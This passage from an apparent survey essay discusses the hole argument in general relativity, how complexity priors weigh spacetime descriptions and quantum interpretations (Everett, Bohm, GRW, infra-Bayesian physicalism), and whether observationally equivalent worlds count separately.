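*The Hole Argument* (Pooley 2020) distinguishes the claim that many such possibilities exist from the claim that the two models can represent different ones. Most replies to the argument reject the first claim.

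Relationalists deny that points exist independently of matter and fields, so there are no independent points to exchange. They still have to explain what the manifold represents. One answer is that fields are extended objects and the manifold represents which parts of different fields coincide. *Lecture Notes on Symmetry Reduction via the Dressing Field Method* (2026) similarly identifies physical spacetime with a network of relations among fields. According to *What Price Fiber Bundle Substantivalism?* (2025), relationalists can still accept that spacetime is real and hold that it exists because physical objects do.

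A substantivalist can instead accept the indeterminism and argue that it is harmless. The past would still determine the whole pattern of events, including a flare two seconds after the hole begins. It would leave open only which spacetime point the flare occupies, and that question has arguably never been part of physics.

Tim Maudlin replies that points have their metrical properties essentially. If point 5 is three seconds before point 8 in the first solution but four seconds before it in the second, at most one solution describes a way these points could be. However, Einstein's theory implies that extra mass near a point would have changed the curvature there. Maudlin has to say that the point with the changed curvature would have been a different point in a different spacetime.

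The most popular reply is that the points exist but have no identities apart from their places in the pattern. A complete description of the pattern is then a complete description of the world, so the two solutions describe the same world. Critics call this position "sophisticated" substantivalism, and some ask whether it is coherent to believe in points without believing in facts about which point is which. *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* (2025) doubts that there is a conflict, and finds it unclear why substantivalists ever had to treat the two solutions as describing different worlds. Cudek (2024), in *Counterparts, Determinism, and the Hole Argument*, defends a related view in which points in different worlds are never identical but can be counterparts, meaning that they correspond to each other.

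One example tests whether we can drop identities and still recognize ordinary indeterminism. An A particle rests exactly halfway between two B particles, and the law requires it to move towards one of them at a set time. The resulting pattern is the same whichever way it moves, so someone who considers only complete patterns has to call the law deterministic. Pooley answers that we should also consider parts of the world. Before the A particle moves, it forms a pair with each B particle, and the two pairs fit exactly the same description. Afterwards, the distance has shrunk in one pair and grown in the other. The law therefore does not determine the future of every part, and we can say this without comparing identities across worlds.

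### Replies from mathematics

Weatherall argues in *Regarding the "Hole Argument"* (2014) that we can block the argument without deciding what exists. Mathematicians treat two spacetimes as the same if an isometry connects them, which is a one-to-one map that preserves the metric. We can compare the two solutions for the galaxy in either of two ways:

- If we match point 5 in the second solution with point 4 in the first, as the map d does, the flares coincide and all the durations agree.
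- If we match each point with itself, the flares do not coincide. But this map is not an isometry, so it gives us no reason to regard the solutions as equivalent.

In Weatherall's view, the hole argument uses the first comparison to show that the solutions are equivalent and the second to show that they differ.

Bryan Roberts replies in *Disregarding the 'Hole Argument'* (2014) that we can use isometric models for the same situation but don't have to. In *On the mathematics and metaphysics of the hole argument* (2021), Pooley and James Read add that a mathematical convention cannot remove possibilities. If there are two possible worlds that differ only in their points, and the mathematics of general relativity cannot distinguish them, then the theory allows both or neither, and it would still be indeterministic.

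*Mathematical Responses to the Hole Argument* (2021) defends Weatherall's approach by arguing that a century of physics gives us good reason to believe that spacetime has the structure described by general relativity. Isometry is the standard of sameness for that structure, so isometric models have nothing left to differ in. This is a good reason not to believe in the extra possibilities, but it isn't neutral about what exists, because it depends on a claim about what spacetime is like.

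Halvorson and Manchak (2021), in *Closing the Hole Argument*, look for a mathematical fact that would make general relativity indeterministic. The candidate they consider is an isometry from a spacetime to itself that moves points inside a hole and leaves everything else fixed. They prove that no such isometry exists. If two isometries between the same two spacetimes agree on any open region, however small, they agree everywhere. In the galaxy, each point in the hole is a definite number of seconds after point 2, so no isometry can move it while point 2 stays in place.

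Tushar Menon and James Read (2024) object that Weatherall's argument does not need this theorem. They also point out that the hole argument uses an isometry between two different solutions, and the theorem allows such isometries. The map d is one, although it is not a symmetry of either solution.

The dispute has since narrowed. Read and Manchak (2026), in *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief Views on Spacetime Rigidity*, prove that three conditions on a collection of spacetimes are equivalent:

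- Two isomorphisms between the same spacetimes that agree on an open region agree everywhere.
- Matching each point with itself is never an isomorphism between a spacetime and the copy produced by a hole map.
- No hole map is an isomorphism from a spacetime to itself.

Halvorson and Manchak's theorem is therefore more relevant to Weatherall's argument than Menon and Read had allowed. How much it matters depends on what we mean by determinism. Read and Manchak compare three definitions. Each begins with a match between the early part of one world and the early part of another:

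- *De dicto* determinism requires that the complete worlds also match in some way.
- *De re* determinism requires that we can extend the early match to the complete worlds.
- The strongest definition, *de re*\*, requires that we can extend it in exactly one way.

The law for the A and B particles is deterministic only in the first sense. If we match the early history with itself but exchange the two B particles, we cannot extend the match, because the A particle moves towards only one of them. The other two definitions differ in a version of flat spacetime that has two points, p and q, with the same surroundings, where ordinary spacetime has one. Exchanging p and q changes nothing else, so a match of everything outside them extends in two ways, and a particle's path could run through either point.

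Large parts of general relativity satisfy even the strongest definition. In the galaxy, if we match every point before the hole with itself, the only way to extend the match is to follow d. Someone who believes in point identities also wants every point inside the hole to match itself, but none of the three definitions requires this.

Landsman (2023), in *Reopening the Hole Argument*, finds the same tension in a standard theorem by Yvonne Choquet-Bruhat and Robert Geroch, who proved that suitable initial data determine a unique largest spacetime of a well-behaved kind. "Unique" here means that any two such spacetimes are isometric, so someone who thinks isometric spacetimes can be different worlds must conclude that the initial data leave something undetermined.

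Treating every pair of isometric spacetimes as one world may also be a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gordon Belot accepts that models related by a hole map represent the same physical system, but argues that models related by some other isometries in general relativity may represent different ones. *The Hole Argument and Beyond, Part I* (2023) mentions isomorphisms that change the structure of spacetime at very great distances.

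### Coordinates in a prior

A program that prints a spacetime has to use coordinates, which Einstein's equations do not supply. Suppose a program has printed the galaxy's history up to point 2. The equations allow it to continue with a flare at point 4 or at point 5, as long as the metric is adjusted to match. The program therefore needs an additional rule, such as "one unit of the coordinate always equals one second". Two programs with the same equations and starting data but different coordinate rules print different histories. Here the apparent indeterminism arises only because the equations leave the coordinate rule unspecified, and any consistent rule removes it.

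There are infinitely many coordinate rules, so one spacetime has infinitely many possible printouts. Physicists deal with a similar excess by grouping solutions. Iftime's *The Hole Argument. Physical Events and the Superspace* describes a "superspace" in which all the solutions that smooth maps turn into one another form a single point. A universal prior can use this grouping either by adding the weights of all the printouts of a spacetime or by counting only one standard printout for each spacetime.

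Suppose each program for a spacetime is followed by a whole number that sets how much the machine stretches the time coordinate. If we encode this number as we encoded the comments in the previous section, the unstretched printout has half the combined weight of all the spacetime's printouts. Choosing it as the standard therefore halves the weight of every spacetime and leaves the odds between them unchanged.

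The weights from the two methods differ by at most a fixed factor if some program can convert every printout into the standard one for its spacetime. If the converter adds c bits, putting it in front of any program that describes the spacetime gives a program for the standard printout that is c bits longer. The standard printout therefore has at least 2^-c of the combined weight. As with the coding theorem, the factor 2^c is the same for all worlds but can be large.

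There may be no converter for histories that have no beginning or end, if a description can start at any moment. The converter would have to return the same starting moment for every description of a given history. We could then decide whether two states belong to the same history by converting both and comparing the results, but no algorithm can decide this in general for a universal cellular automaton.

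Symmetric worlds show that it also matters whether we count printouts or programs. Return to the two particles, and consider three ways to weigh a printout that lists the box of particle 1 and then the box of particle 2:

| Method | Both left | One in each | Both right | Probability that both are in one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each printout | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Programs that use one bit to place each particle | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
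| Programs that choose an unlabelled arrangement, then use one bit to decide whether to exchange the labels | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last row assumes that each unlabelled arrangement takes the same number of bits to describe. Exchanging the labels leaves the printout LL unchanged, so LL has two programs, while LR and RL have one each. Summing over programs therefore makes up for the symmetric arrangement having fewer printouts. Similarly, a spacetime with many symmetries has fewer distinct printouts, because some changes of coordinates leave its printout unchanged. A prior that counts each printout once would disadvantage such spacetimes, which a prior that sums over programs can avoid.

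A program also has to choose absolute velocities, which the laws leave open, because it needs a standard of rest to print the positions of particles from moment to moment. If Newton was right about absolute space, each choice describes a different world, and a prior based on program length favours simple values, such as zero for the average velocity of all matter. No observation could support or correct that preference. If spacetime is Galilean, the choices are different descriptions of the same world, and we can add their weights.

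### Whether a program can express a bare difference of identity

Someone who believes that points have their own identities can say that "flare at point 4" and "flare at point 5" describe different worlds only if the symbol 4 names the same point in both printouts, and neither printout includes a rule that it does. If we match points by the time since the hole began, point 4 in the first printout corresponds to point 5 in the second, and both printouts describe the same world.

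Printing a proper name such as "Fred" next to the point with the flare does not help, because we would still need a rule stating that "Fred" names the same point in another printout. If the name stands for a real feature of the point, such as a visible mark, the worlds no longer differ only in which point has the flare.

Halvorson and Manchak make a related point about theories. The theory "there are exactly two things" has infinitely many models, since any two objects satisfy it, but someone who believes it is not claiming that there are infinitely many possibilities. Most physical theories likewise have no names for individual points, so it is hard to say what it would mean for them to determine which point is which.

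We can still decide by convention that two printouts represent worlds that differ only in their individuals, and Pooley's version of the hole argument requires only this. But the convention would determine the prior weights. Suppose two boxes each hold 500 of 1,000 identical particles. There are about 2^995 ways to assign the labels. A very short program puts particles 1 to 500 in the left box, while a typical assignment takes nearly 1,000 bits to specify. If the labels named real individuals, the orderly assignment would be far more probable than any typical one. If we gave the same individuals different numbers, the prior would favour a different assignment.

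Someone who believes in these differences could avoid this by dividing each pattern's weight equally among the ways of assigning individuals to it. This works for 1,000 particles but fails for a spacetime with infinitely many points and assignments, because equal positive shares would add up to infinity.

Even if spacetime points have no identities of their own, a hypothesis may have to specify how the points of different spacetimes match. A quantum theory of gravity may allow a superposition of two spacetimes, and *Quantum Reference Frames in terms of Tetrads* (2026) examines which of their points can be treated as the same. Its formalism allows almost any smooth matching, so rejecting point identities does not determine which one to use.

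## Quantum interpretations as a test of complexity priors over worlds

Physicists agree on how to predict the results of quantum experiments, but they disagree about what kind of world produces them. Their main proposals are different mathematical objects that lead to nearly the same observations, so a reasoner choosing between them must rely largely on its prior.

The disagreement comes from measurement. A quantum system has a wavefunction, which gives each possible arrangement of its particles an amplitude, and the Schrödinger equation determines how the wavefunction changes. Suppose an electron's spin is in an equal superposition of up and down, and a device measures it by moving a pointer. The equation implies that the device joins the superposition:

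(|up, pointer left⟩ + |down, pointer right⟩) / √2.

Nobody has seen a pointer in two places, so textbooks add two rules. The Born rule sets the probability of each result equal to its Born weight, the squared size of its amplitude, which is 1/2 here. The wavefunction then collapses after the measurement, leaving only the part with the observed result. The Copenhagen interpretation treats these rules as a method for predicting observations. It does not specify which physical processes count as measurements, so it is not a world hypothesis.

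### Three kinds of world

Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, published in 1957, drops the collapse. The world is the history of a single wavefunction that always obeys the Schrödinger equation. Interaction with air, light and other surroundings quickly stops the parts of the wavefunction with different pointer positions from interfering, a process called decoherence. These parts then develop as separate branches, each containing an observer who sees one result.

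De Broglie–Bohm theory keeps Everett's wavefunction and adds particles with definite positions. Particle k is at position Qₖ and has the velocity

dQₖ/dt = (ħ/mₖ) Im(∇ₖψ / ψ),

where mₖ is its mass, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and we evaluate the wavefunction ψ and its gradient at the actual positions of all the particles. The pointer is on the left if its particles are there. If the Born weights give the probabilities of the initial positions, this law ensures that they also do so at every later time, and measurements follow the Born rule.

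In 1986 Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed that collapses happen by themselves. In their theory, GRW, each particle has a small chance of triggering a collapse, which shrinks the wavefunction to a region about 10^-7 metres wide around one possible position of that particle, with positions of greater Born weight being more likely. At the rate they suggested, 10^-16 per second, a single particle triggers a collapse about once every 300 million years on average. But a pointer with 10^23 particles undergoes about 10 million collapses per second. Its particles are all on the left in one branch and all on the right in the other, so a single collapse almost completely removes one branch.

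| | Everett | De Broglie–Bohm | GRW |
|---|---|---|---|
| World at one moment | Wavefunction | Wavefunction and particle positions | Wavefunction |
| Law | Schrödinger equation | Schrödinger equation and the velocity law | Schrödinger equation, interrupted by random collapses |
| After the pointer moves | Two branches | Two branches, with the particles in one | Almost entirely one branch |
| What the law leaves open | Initial wavefunction | Initial wavefunction and positions | Initial wavefunction and the details of every collapse |

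Everett's world and Bohm's are observationally equivalent, at least where relativity does not matter, provided that the initial particle positions in Bohm's follow the Born weights. GRW is not equivalent to either, because its collapses have effects that the other two theories do not predict. Both Bohm's theory and GRW are consistent with Bell's theorem because they are nonlocal. In Bohm's theory, for example, the velocity of one particle can depend on the position of another far away.

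### Looking for collapses

If collapses occur, sufficiently large objects should stop showing interference. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (2025) describes interference of sodium particles with more than 7,000 atoms and a mass above 170,000 daltons each. One dalton is roughly the mass of a proton or neutron, so in the original GRW theory the average wait for a collapse in such a particle would be nearly 2,000 years. The experiment therefore could not detect collapses at that rate. According to *Reflections on future problems in cluster science* (2026), the next aim is to observe interference in particles with masses of millions of daltons. At one million daltons, the average wait would still be about 300 years.

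The side effects of collapses are easier to detect. Collapses push particles around at random, which heats matter and makes charged particles emit radiation. Most experiments test continuous spontaneous localization (CSL), a version of GRW in which a random noise field acts all the time. CSL has two parameters, a collapse rate λ and a length r_C beyond which the noise suppresses superpositions.

Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, searched for this radiation in four months of data from an underground liquid xenon dark matter detector in Italy. They looked for X-rays of 1 to 140 keV. At these energies the wavelength is comparable to the size of an atom, so radiation from the electrons partly cancels radiation from the protons, and their analysis was the first to include this effect. They found no significant excess over the known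 background and concluded that λ/r_C² is below 3.0 × 10^-3 per second per square metre. The values that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber suggested give 10^-16/(10^-7)² = 10^-2, more than three times the limit. The data exclude these values at 9.1 standard deviations.

The exclusion assumes white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies. If the noise has no high frequencies, it produces no X-rays. Zeng, Bassi and colleagues (2026), in *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics*, compare the limits on λ for r_C = 10^-7 metres:

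| Evidence | Upper limit on λ, per second | Can a frequency cutoff evade it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous radiation | 3 × 10^-17 | Yes |
| Heating of very cold crystals | 3.3 × 10^-11 | Yes |
| Heat given off by Neptune | 6.6 × 10^-11 | Yes |
| Motion of a cold, layered cantilever | 2 × 10^-10 | No |

The strongest limit that still holds with a cutoff is therefore about two million times the GRW rate. Zeng and colleagues propose to lower it to 1.8 × 10^-11 using cesium atoms confined to thousands of narrow tubes. The atoms would be in a state that even slight heating destroys, so collapses would show up as lost atoms. A test on existing equipment not built for this purpose reached only 4.3 × 10^-7.

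A cutoff protects GRW's values but adds a parameter to the theory, which lengthens its program. Defenders of collapse can't lower λ indefinitely either, because the theory must still explain why we never see superpositions. One common requirement is that a barely visible disk of graphene, 10 micrometres in radius, collapse within about 10 milliseconds, roughly the time resolution of the eye.

The Diósi–Penrose model links collapse to gravity and has one adjustable length, R₀. Aprile and colleagues find that R₀ must be above 4.9 × 10^-10 metres. Collapse is quick enough for an object 10 micrometres across only if R₀ is below about 10^-7 metres, so the remaining values span a factor of about 200.

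### Counting laws instead of objects

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Decoherence is Simple* defends many worlds against the common objection that Occam's razor forbids such a vast number of unobservable worlds. He argues that the objection misunderstands simplicity, because Solomonoff's prior depends on the length of a program and not on how much memory it uses. A gram of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10^23 atoms, which does not make atomic theory improbable, but a theory with that many separate laws would be. The Schrödinger equation generates all the branches, so a program does not have to list them. A collapse theory uses the same equation and adds a rule, which should make its program longer.

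Yudkowsky supports this with the example of a spaceship that flies so far away that the expansion of the universe prevents any further contact. If Occam's razor counted objects, we should believe that the ship vanishes at that point, because this would remove many particles from our theory without changing any prediction. But a program that makes the ship vanish needs an extra law. Penalizing size has also led to mistakes in the past, when some people used Occam's razor to reject the idea that certain nebulae were distant galaxies because it implied so many more stars.

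Yudkowsky adds that objects do count against a theory if it has to mention them individually. If a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, "my friend will win" involves fewer people than "someone will win", but it is less probable because it singles out a particular person.

Tegmark (1996), in *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?*, makes a related argument about the state of the world. In his example, an experimenter prepares n silver atoms and measures whether each one's spin is up or down. If the wavefunction never collapses, the final state contains all 2^n series of results and is as easy to describe as the initial state. Describing just one of the series takes n bits, so if the wavefunction does collapse, each measurement adds one bit to the description of the world.

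Tegmark extends this to the universe by assuming that it began in a simple state that was the same everywhere. The uncertainty principle requires such a state to be a superposition of slightly different densities, and gravity amplifies these differences into stars and planets. For every possible place, the wavefunction today would then include branches with a planet there, but as a whole it would still be the same everywhere. An observer in one branch would see a complicated sky, although the initial wavefunction and the laws describe everything. Nobody knows whether the initial state was simple, but Tegmark finds it plausible because defining a field theory also defines its vacuum, the state of lowest energy, and the early universe may have been in a similar state.

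Aaronson, in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, accepts that many worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics if the theory applies to the whole universe. But he calls the inference to other branches "brittle" because a single discovery could overturn it. For example, physicists have proposed putting a small mirror into a superposition of two positions with noticeably different gravitational fields. If no interference appeared, and ordinary decoherence could not explain why, the argument for other branches would fail. Aaronson finds the existing collapse models unconvincing, but he gives roughly even odds that quantum mechanics extends unchanged to everyday objects and the gravity of the universe.

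The decisive test would be an experiment that the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined. A friend measures an electron's spin inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then tests the whole laboratory for interference between the two possible results. Interference would mean that the friend had been in a superposition of seeing spin up and seeing spin down. Aaronson doubts that anyone could perform this experiment on a conscious being, even in principle.

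### The bits that pick out a branch

A program that prints the wavefunction does not print what anyone observes. In a typical branch, Angélica has written down one particular series of results, and a theory that predicts her observations must specify that series. We can count the bits this takes using Hutter's history program q and observer program s.

Suppose a camera records 100 spin measurements, each with two equally likely outcomes. GRW, Bohmian mechanics and Everett's theory all need E bits to specify the Schrödinger equation and the initial wavefunction, and A bits to find the camera and read its file. GRW needs another C bits for the collapse rule, Bohmian mechanics another G bits for the velocity law and the distribution of initial positions, and Everett's theory another B bits for a rule that identifies and weights branches.

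| | Everett | De Broglie–Bohm | GRW |
|---|---|---|---|
| History program q | E | E + G + 100 | E + C + 100 |
| Observer program s | A + B + 100 | A | A |
| Total | E + A + B + 100 | E + A + G + 100 | E + A + C + 100 |

The total for each theory includes the 100 bits. In GRW they record the outcomes of the collapses, in Bohm they specify the initial positions precisely enough to determine the results, and in Everett they identify a branch. A complete GRW history also includes many collapses elsewhere, but q can use any short rule to set the outcomes of those that do not affect the camera. In Hutter's probabilistic version, the 100 bits move to the term |log2 P(o)| for all three theories.

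The comparison no longer includes Tegmark's n bits. It depends only on B, G and C, and does not change with the number of measurements the camera records. Suppose the collapse rule takes 60 bits. If the branch rule takes 50, Everett's pair has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of GRW's. If it takes 70, GRW's pair has that advantage instead.

Measurements with uneven odds show why a branch rule needs the Born weights. Suppose each spin has a 90 percent chance of being up, and the camera records 90 ups and 10 downs. If s treats the two branches at each measurement as equally probable, the address still takes 100 bits. If s uses the Born weights, likely branches get shorter addresses, and this one takes about 47 bits. Ignoring the weights therefore adds about 53 bits per 100 measurements, so experience soon favours the Born weights, though it does not explain them. Yudkowsky acknowledges the question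 of why measurements do not all seem to have even odds if both results occur.

The branch rule also has to connect one observation to the next. For a single observation, s can choose an arrangement of the particles at random, using the Born weights, and output what the camera shows there. If s chooses again for every observation, it jumps between branches, and the camera's file may not match s's earlier outputs. If s instead keeps only the exact arrangement it chose, the uncertainty principle makes the particles' momenta completely random, and the camera flies apart. A better rule keeps every part of the wavefunction that matches the camera's record, discards the rest and rescales what remains. Alternatively, s can choose only once, at the end, and read the whole series of observations from the file.

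A branch rule of this type keeps one part and discards the rest, as the textbook collapse does, so it is a collapse rule moved from q to s. This weakens the claim that many worlds is simpler because it has no such rule. Many worlds may still have a small advantage over GRW, since s has to recognize the camera's record anyway, while GRW needs values for λ and r_C and perhaps a cutoff. But nobody has written these programs, and the choice of universal machine could change the comparison by more than that advantage.

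Since moving work from s to q barely changes the total, q could instead calculate the whole wavefunction but print only the selected branch. The printed world would then contain only that branch. Hutter's criterion therefore gives little reason to believe in the other branches, even if the shortest program calculates them.

### Deriving the Born weights

Many worlds would have a clearer advantage if the Born weights followed from the Schrödinger equation alone, because the branch rule would then not need to specify them. Everett proved that the Born rule follows if an outcome's probability depends only on its amplitude. A later theorem by Gleason and Busch shows that the Born rule is the only one for which probabilities sum to one and an outcome's probability does not depend on which alternatives we list with it. Critics reply that neither result explains why amplitudes should determine probabilities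 when every branch exists.

Randall (2016), in *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*, tries to answer them by counting programs. In one thought experiment, a machine makes three copies of a person and puts each in a room with a closed box. Two boxes contain a live cat and one contains a dead cat, so the chance of finding a live cat is 2/3. If the two rooms with live cats are exactly alike, one could argue that they contain only one distinct observer, but the chance is still 2/3. Randall concludes that we should not count observers, and proposes that in a world that is nothing but a wavefunction, we should instead count the programs that output each experience.

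Amplitudes can cancel, whereas adding programs can only increase a total. Randall responds to this difficulty by interpreting amplitudes as changes in information content. But this approach assumes that program counts give objective probabilities, so it can't independently support a prior based on program length.

A successful derivation might also save few bits, because squaring the size of a number takes a very short instruction. The harder part of the branch rule is identifying the camera's record and following it over time. A derivation would have to explain how a wavefunction gives rise to a series of observations to shorten the rule substantially.

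### Weighing worlds or weighing observations

If a reasoner only predicts observations, it hardly matters whether Everett or Bohm has more weight, because both make the same predictions. GRW's predictions differ slightly, and experiments can test the differences.

If a reasoner weighs complete histories, the Everett interpretation starts with an advantage of a factor of 2^(C+100), because its history takes E bits and a GRW history with one particular series of results takes E + C + 100. Whether the advantage survives depends on what the reasoner counts as evidence. An Everett world is certain to contain a camera that records the observed series, because it contains cameras that record every possible series. If the evidence is only that such a camera exists somewhere, the full advantage remains, but Hutter's universe that lists every finite pattern would then have an even larger one.

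If the evidence is that this particular camera recorded the series, the Everett world gives it a probability of 2^-100, and deriving that number requires a branch rule. The 100 bits cancel, as in the comparison of Hutter's pairs. Yudkowsky's lottery supports this way of counting. A description of many worlds does not have to specify the other branches individually, but a prediction of what one observer sees has to specify that observer's branch.

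The choice between quantum interpretations can affect the plans of an agent with goals beyond its own observations. Suppose the agent wants diamonds to exist somewhere and can make their existence depend on a quantum coin toss. The toss could leave no diamonds at all in a GRW world, whereas in an Everett world one branch is certain to contain them. If the agent instead cares about the average number of diamonds, with each branch weighted by its Born weight, the same plan is best in both worlds.

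### Whether Bohm's particles do anything

Bohm's wavefunction never collapses, so it contains every branch that Everett's does, including patterns that look exactly like people making measurements. The wavefunction guides the particles without being affected by them. Critics conclude that Bohm's theory is many worlds with added particles that mark one branch but don't change what happens in any branch. A person in an unmarked branch would presumably feel just as real and also believe that their branch contained the particles.

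Defenders of Bohm's theory reply that only particles make up matter. On one version of this view, the wavefunction is more like a law than a physical thing, because its role is to determine how particles move. A branch without particles then contains no people, just as an equation that describes a planet is not a planet. The empty branches still influence the particles if they later interfere with the branch that contains them, so the theory has to include them.

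The dispute therefore depends on what an observer is, which neither the Schrödinger equation nor the velocity law settles. If the right pattern in a wavefunction is enough, Bohm's theory contains Everett's observers, and the particles make no difference to them. If an observer must be made of particles, Everett's world contains no observers.

The particles are useful in Hutter's framework because they give s a definite arrangement to read at every moment. They also move continuously, so s does not need a rule to stay in one branch. The marker plays no role in the dynamics, but it serves as part of the bridge rule. It shortens the total description only if G is smaller than B, because the 100 bits that would have located the branch now specify the initial positions.

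Kosoy raises two further problems in a review published below *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. First, Bohm's theory requires observations to depend only on positions, and Kosoy thinks this is probably false even for humans. This problem is less serious for Hutter's camera, because different files that people can read also differ in the positions of some particles. Second, the theory needs a preferred standard of rest that no experiment can detect, which conflicts with relativity. By Earman's principle, this standard would count as excess structure.

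### Quantum mechanics in infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy also argues that the Copenhagen interpretation gives no expected value for things that an agent cares about but does not observe, and that many worlds includes such things but gives no probabilities for a series of observations without Copenhagen's rule. The essay instead proposes an approach based on which computations a quantum world runs.

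Its model consists of an agent with a memory tape and a quantum environment. At each step, the agent records an observation and takes the action its policy prescribes. The whole system obeys the Schrödinger equation throughout. The policy is the only program on the list, and the agent is completely uncertain about which policy it follows.

A physical state in this model lists the result of every possible measurement on the agent and environment together. For each policy, the Born rule gives the probabilities for each measurement separately. The belief allows any correlations between different measurements, because quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for measurements that nobody can perform together. Unlike Bohm's theory, the model therefore does not treat positions as special.

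The bridge transform then determines which copies of the agent the world contains. A copy that has seen a certain series exists if the physical facts determine what the policy does after that series. The monotonicity principle prevents the theory from ever ruling out an extra copy, so the useful quantity is the largest probability that a copy does not exist.

The essay uses a single qubit to show that two hoped-for exact agreements with Copenhagen fail. The first would be that the largest probability that no copy sees a series equals 1 minus the series' Born probability. The second would be that two copies with conflicting memories never have to exist together. In the example, the qubit is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and the agent observes it and then takes action a or b.

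Suppose its policy is to take a whatever it sees. Consider a measurement that checks whether the agent and qubit together are in exactly the state that this policy produces:

| Action after seeing 0 | Action after seeing 1 | Probability that the check succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1 |
| a | b | 1/4 |
| b | a | 1/4 |
| b | b | 0 |

If no copy sees 0, the facts must leave open what the agent would do after seeing 0, so they must be consistent with one of the last two rows. The total weight of such cases is at most 1/4 + 0 = 1/4, whereas Copenhagen gives a probability of 1/2 that the agent does not see 0, so the first agreement fails. If at least one of the two copies is missing, the facts must be consistent with one of the last three rows, so the total weight of these cases is at most 1/4 + 1/4 + 0 = 1/2. The world therefore contains both copies at least half the time, and the second agreement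 fails too. The essay suggests that both agreements may hold in the limit of very many possible actions, but does not prove it.

Theorem 4.19 establishes a weaker connection. It bounds the largest probability that no copy sees an event, both above and below, by functions of the event's Born probability p. We can obtain such bounds from two observations:

1. Reading the memory tape reveals the event, and the action that followed, with probability p. The probability that no copy sees the event is therefore at most 1 − p.
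2. Compare the agent's policy with one that differs only after the event. The resulting quantum states share a part with Born weight 1 − p. For any measurement, the total variation distance between the results under the two policies is at most √(p(2 − p)). The event can therefore be unseen with probability at least 1 − √(p(2 − p)).

| Born probability of the event | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
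| 0.0001 | 0.986 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The bounds are loose for a single even-odds measurement but become tight for very unlikely and very likely events. The Born probability of fewer than 400 ups in 1,000 even-odds measurements is about 10^-10, so under the theory the agent can be almost certain that no copy sees such a result. Kosoy summarizes this as a many-worlds theory in which only some branches exist, and in which every statistical test eventually confirms Copenhagen's probabilities for every copy. Oddly, branches can seem to disappear, because the largest probability that a copy does not exist can be lower for an early part of a series than for all its continuations together.

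The results for decisions are similar. If the agent can always get from any observed state to any other, the best policies under Copenhagen and under this theory have the same average loss in the long run. The losses can differ if the first measurement has permanent consequences, because this theory tends to give more weight to branches with lower losses.

The two approaches also differ in Wigner's experiment. Suppose the friend can act on the electron after measuring it, and wants to avoid one of Wigner's possible results. If she believes that her measurement caused a collapse, she chooses the policy that would be best for a single definite spin. If the laboratory is still in a superposition, another policy is better, and infra-Bayesian physicalism recommends that policy.

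This treatment does not show which interpretation has the shortest program, because the theory still lacks a simplicity prior. It also assumes the Born rule for every measurement instead of deriving it. The model separates the agent from its environment, although infra-Bayesian physicalism was meant to avoid such a division. It also stipulates how the policy affects physics. A fuller version would need a "theory of origin" that explains how the agent arises in the world. Kosoy also notes that the results still need to be checked for the version of the theory without the monotonicity principle.

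## Whether worlds that differ only unobservably should count once or twice

Suppose we send a photon into a void between clusters of galaxies, where we expect it to hit nothing. We cannot catch up with it, because it travels at the speed of light. For a while, someone far away could still intercept it and send us a message. But the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so the photon eventually crosses our cosmic horizon, and no message sent from beyond it could ever reach us.

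Let C be a world in which the photon continues after that moment, and V a world in which it vanishes. All our observations, past and future, are the same in both. A reasoner can treat C and V as two hypotheses with separate weights or as two descriptions of one hypothesis. It must also decide whether the second description adds to the total weight or only takes a share of it.

### Laws that imply unseen things

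In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky treats C and V as two hypotheses and prefers C. On this view, we assign a probability to a set of laws that explain many observations, not directly to the photon's survival. These laws imply that the photon continues, so if we give them a probability of 0.99, we must give its survival at least 0.99, provided that nothing is in its way. As with the vanishing spaceship in the previous section, a program for V needs an extra rule, and since every place has its own horizon, the rule has to refer to ours. If the rule takes 20 bits, V has about a millionth of C's weight, and no observation will change that ratio.

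Yudkowsky calls the continuing photon an "implied" invisible. The laws do not imply an "additional" invisible, such as an unseen speck of dust that stops the photon just past the horizon, so it keeps its low prior probability. Swinburne, in *Cosmological Horizons* (1966), draws a related distinction. We can use the laws of physics to predict how a galaxy will develop after we lose sight of it. For regions we have never seen, we also need the cosmological principle, which assumes that the universe beyond the horizon is much like the part within it.

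The preference for C depends on what we count as simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Lavoisier, who warned against multiplying entities, and Einstein, who wanted to deduce as many facts as possible from the fewest hypotheses or axioms. Lavoisier's rule seems to favour V, which has one fewer photon, while Einstein's favours C.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a simulation's program must include the positions of particles as well as the laws. But the photon adds no bits to C, because a program that reproduces our observations already includes its launch. Another reader suggested a small penalty for memory. If the penalty were the base-2 logarithm of the memory used, a law that deleted everything past the horizon and so needed only a thousandth of the memory would have a penalty about 10 bits smaller. That would offset half the length of a 20-bit deletion rule.

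*Occam's Razor* (2016) raises a more basic doubt about whether simpler theories are more likely to be true. Successful predictions cannot settle this here, because they support V and C equally.

### Counting by observations

One position counts each class of observationally equivalent worlds once:

1. A claim about the world has content only if it makes a difference to some observation.
2. Whether the photon continues makes no such difference.
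3. Therefore, C and V are one hypothesis, and the choice between them is a convention.

The claim about content seems too strict. Yudkowsky's *The Fabric of Real Things* considers the statement that on March 22, 2003, the particles at the center of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. No experiment will ever test this, but it seems false rather than meaningless. The objection is more serious when people are involved. A reader of the essay about the photon imagines a sealed box in which a machine tortures someone for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. Anyone who wants to prevent this must believe that what happens in the box is a matter of fact, not convention.

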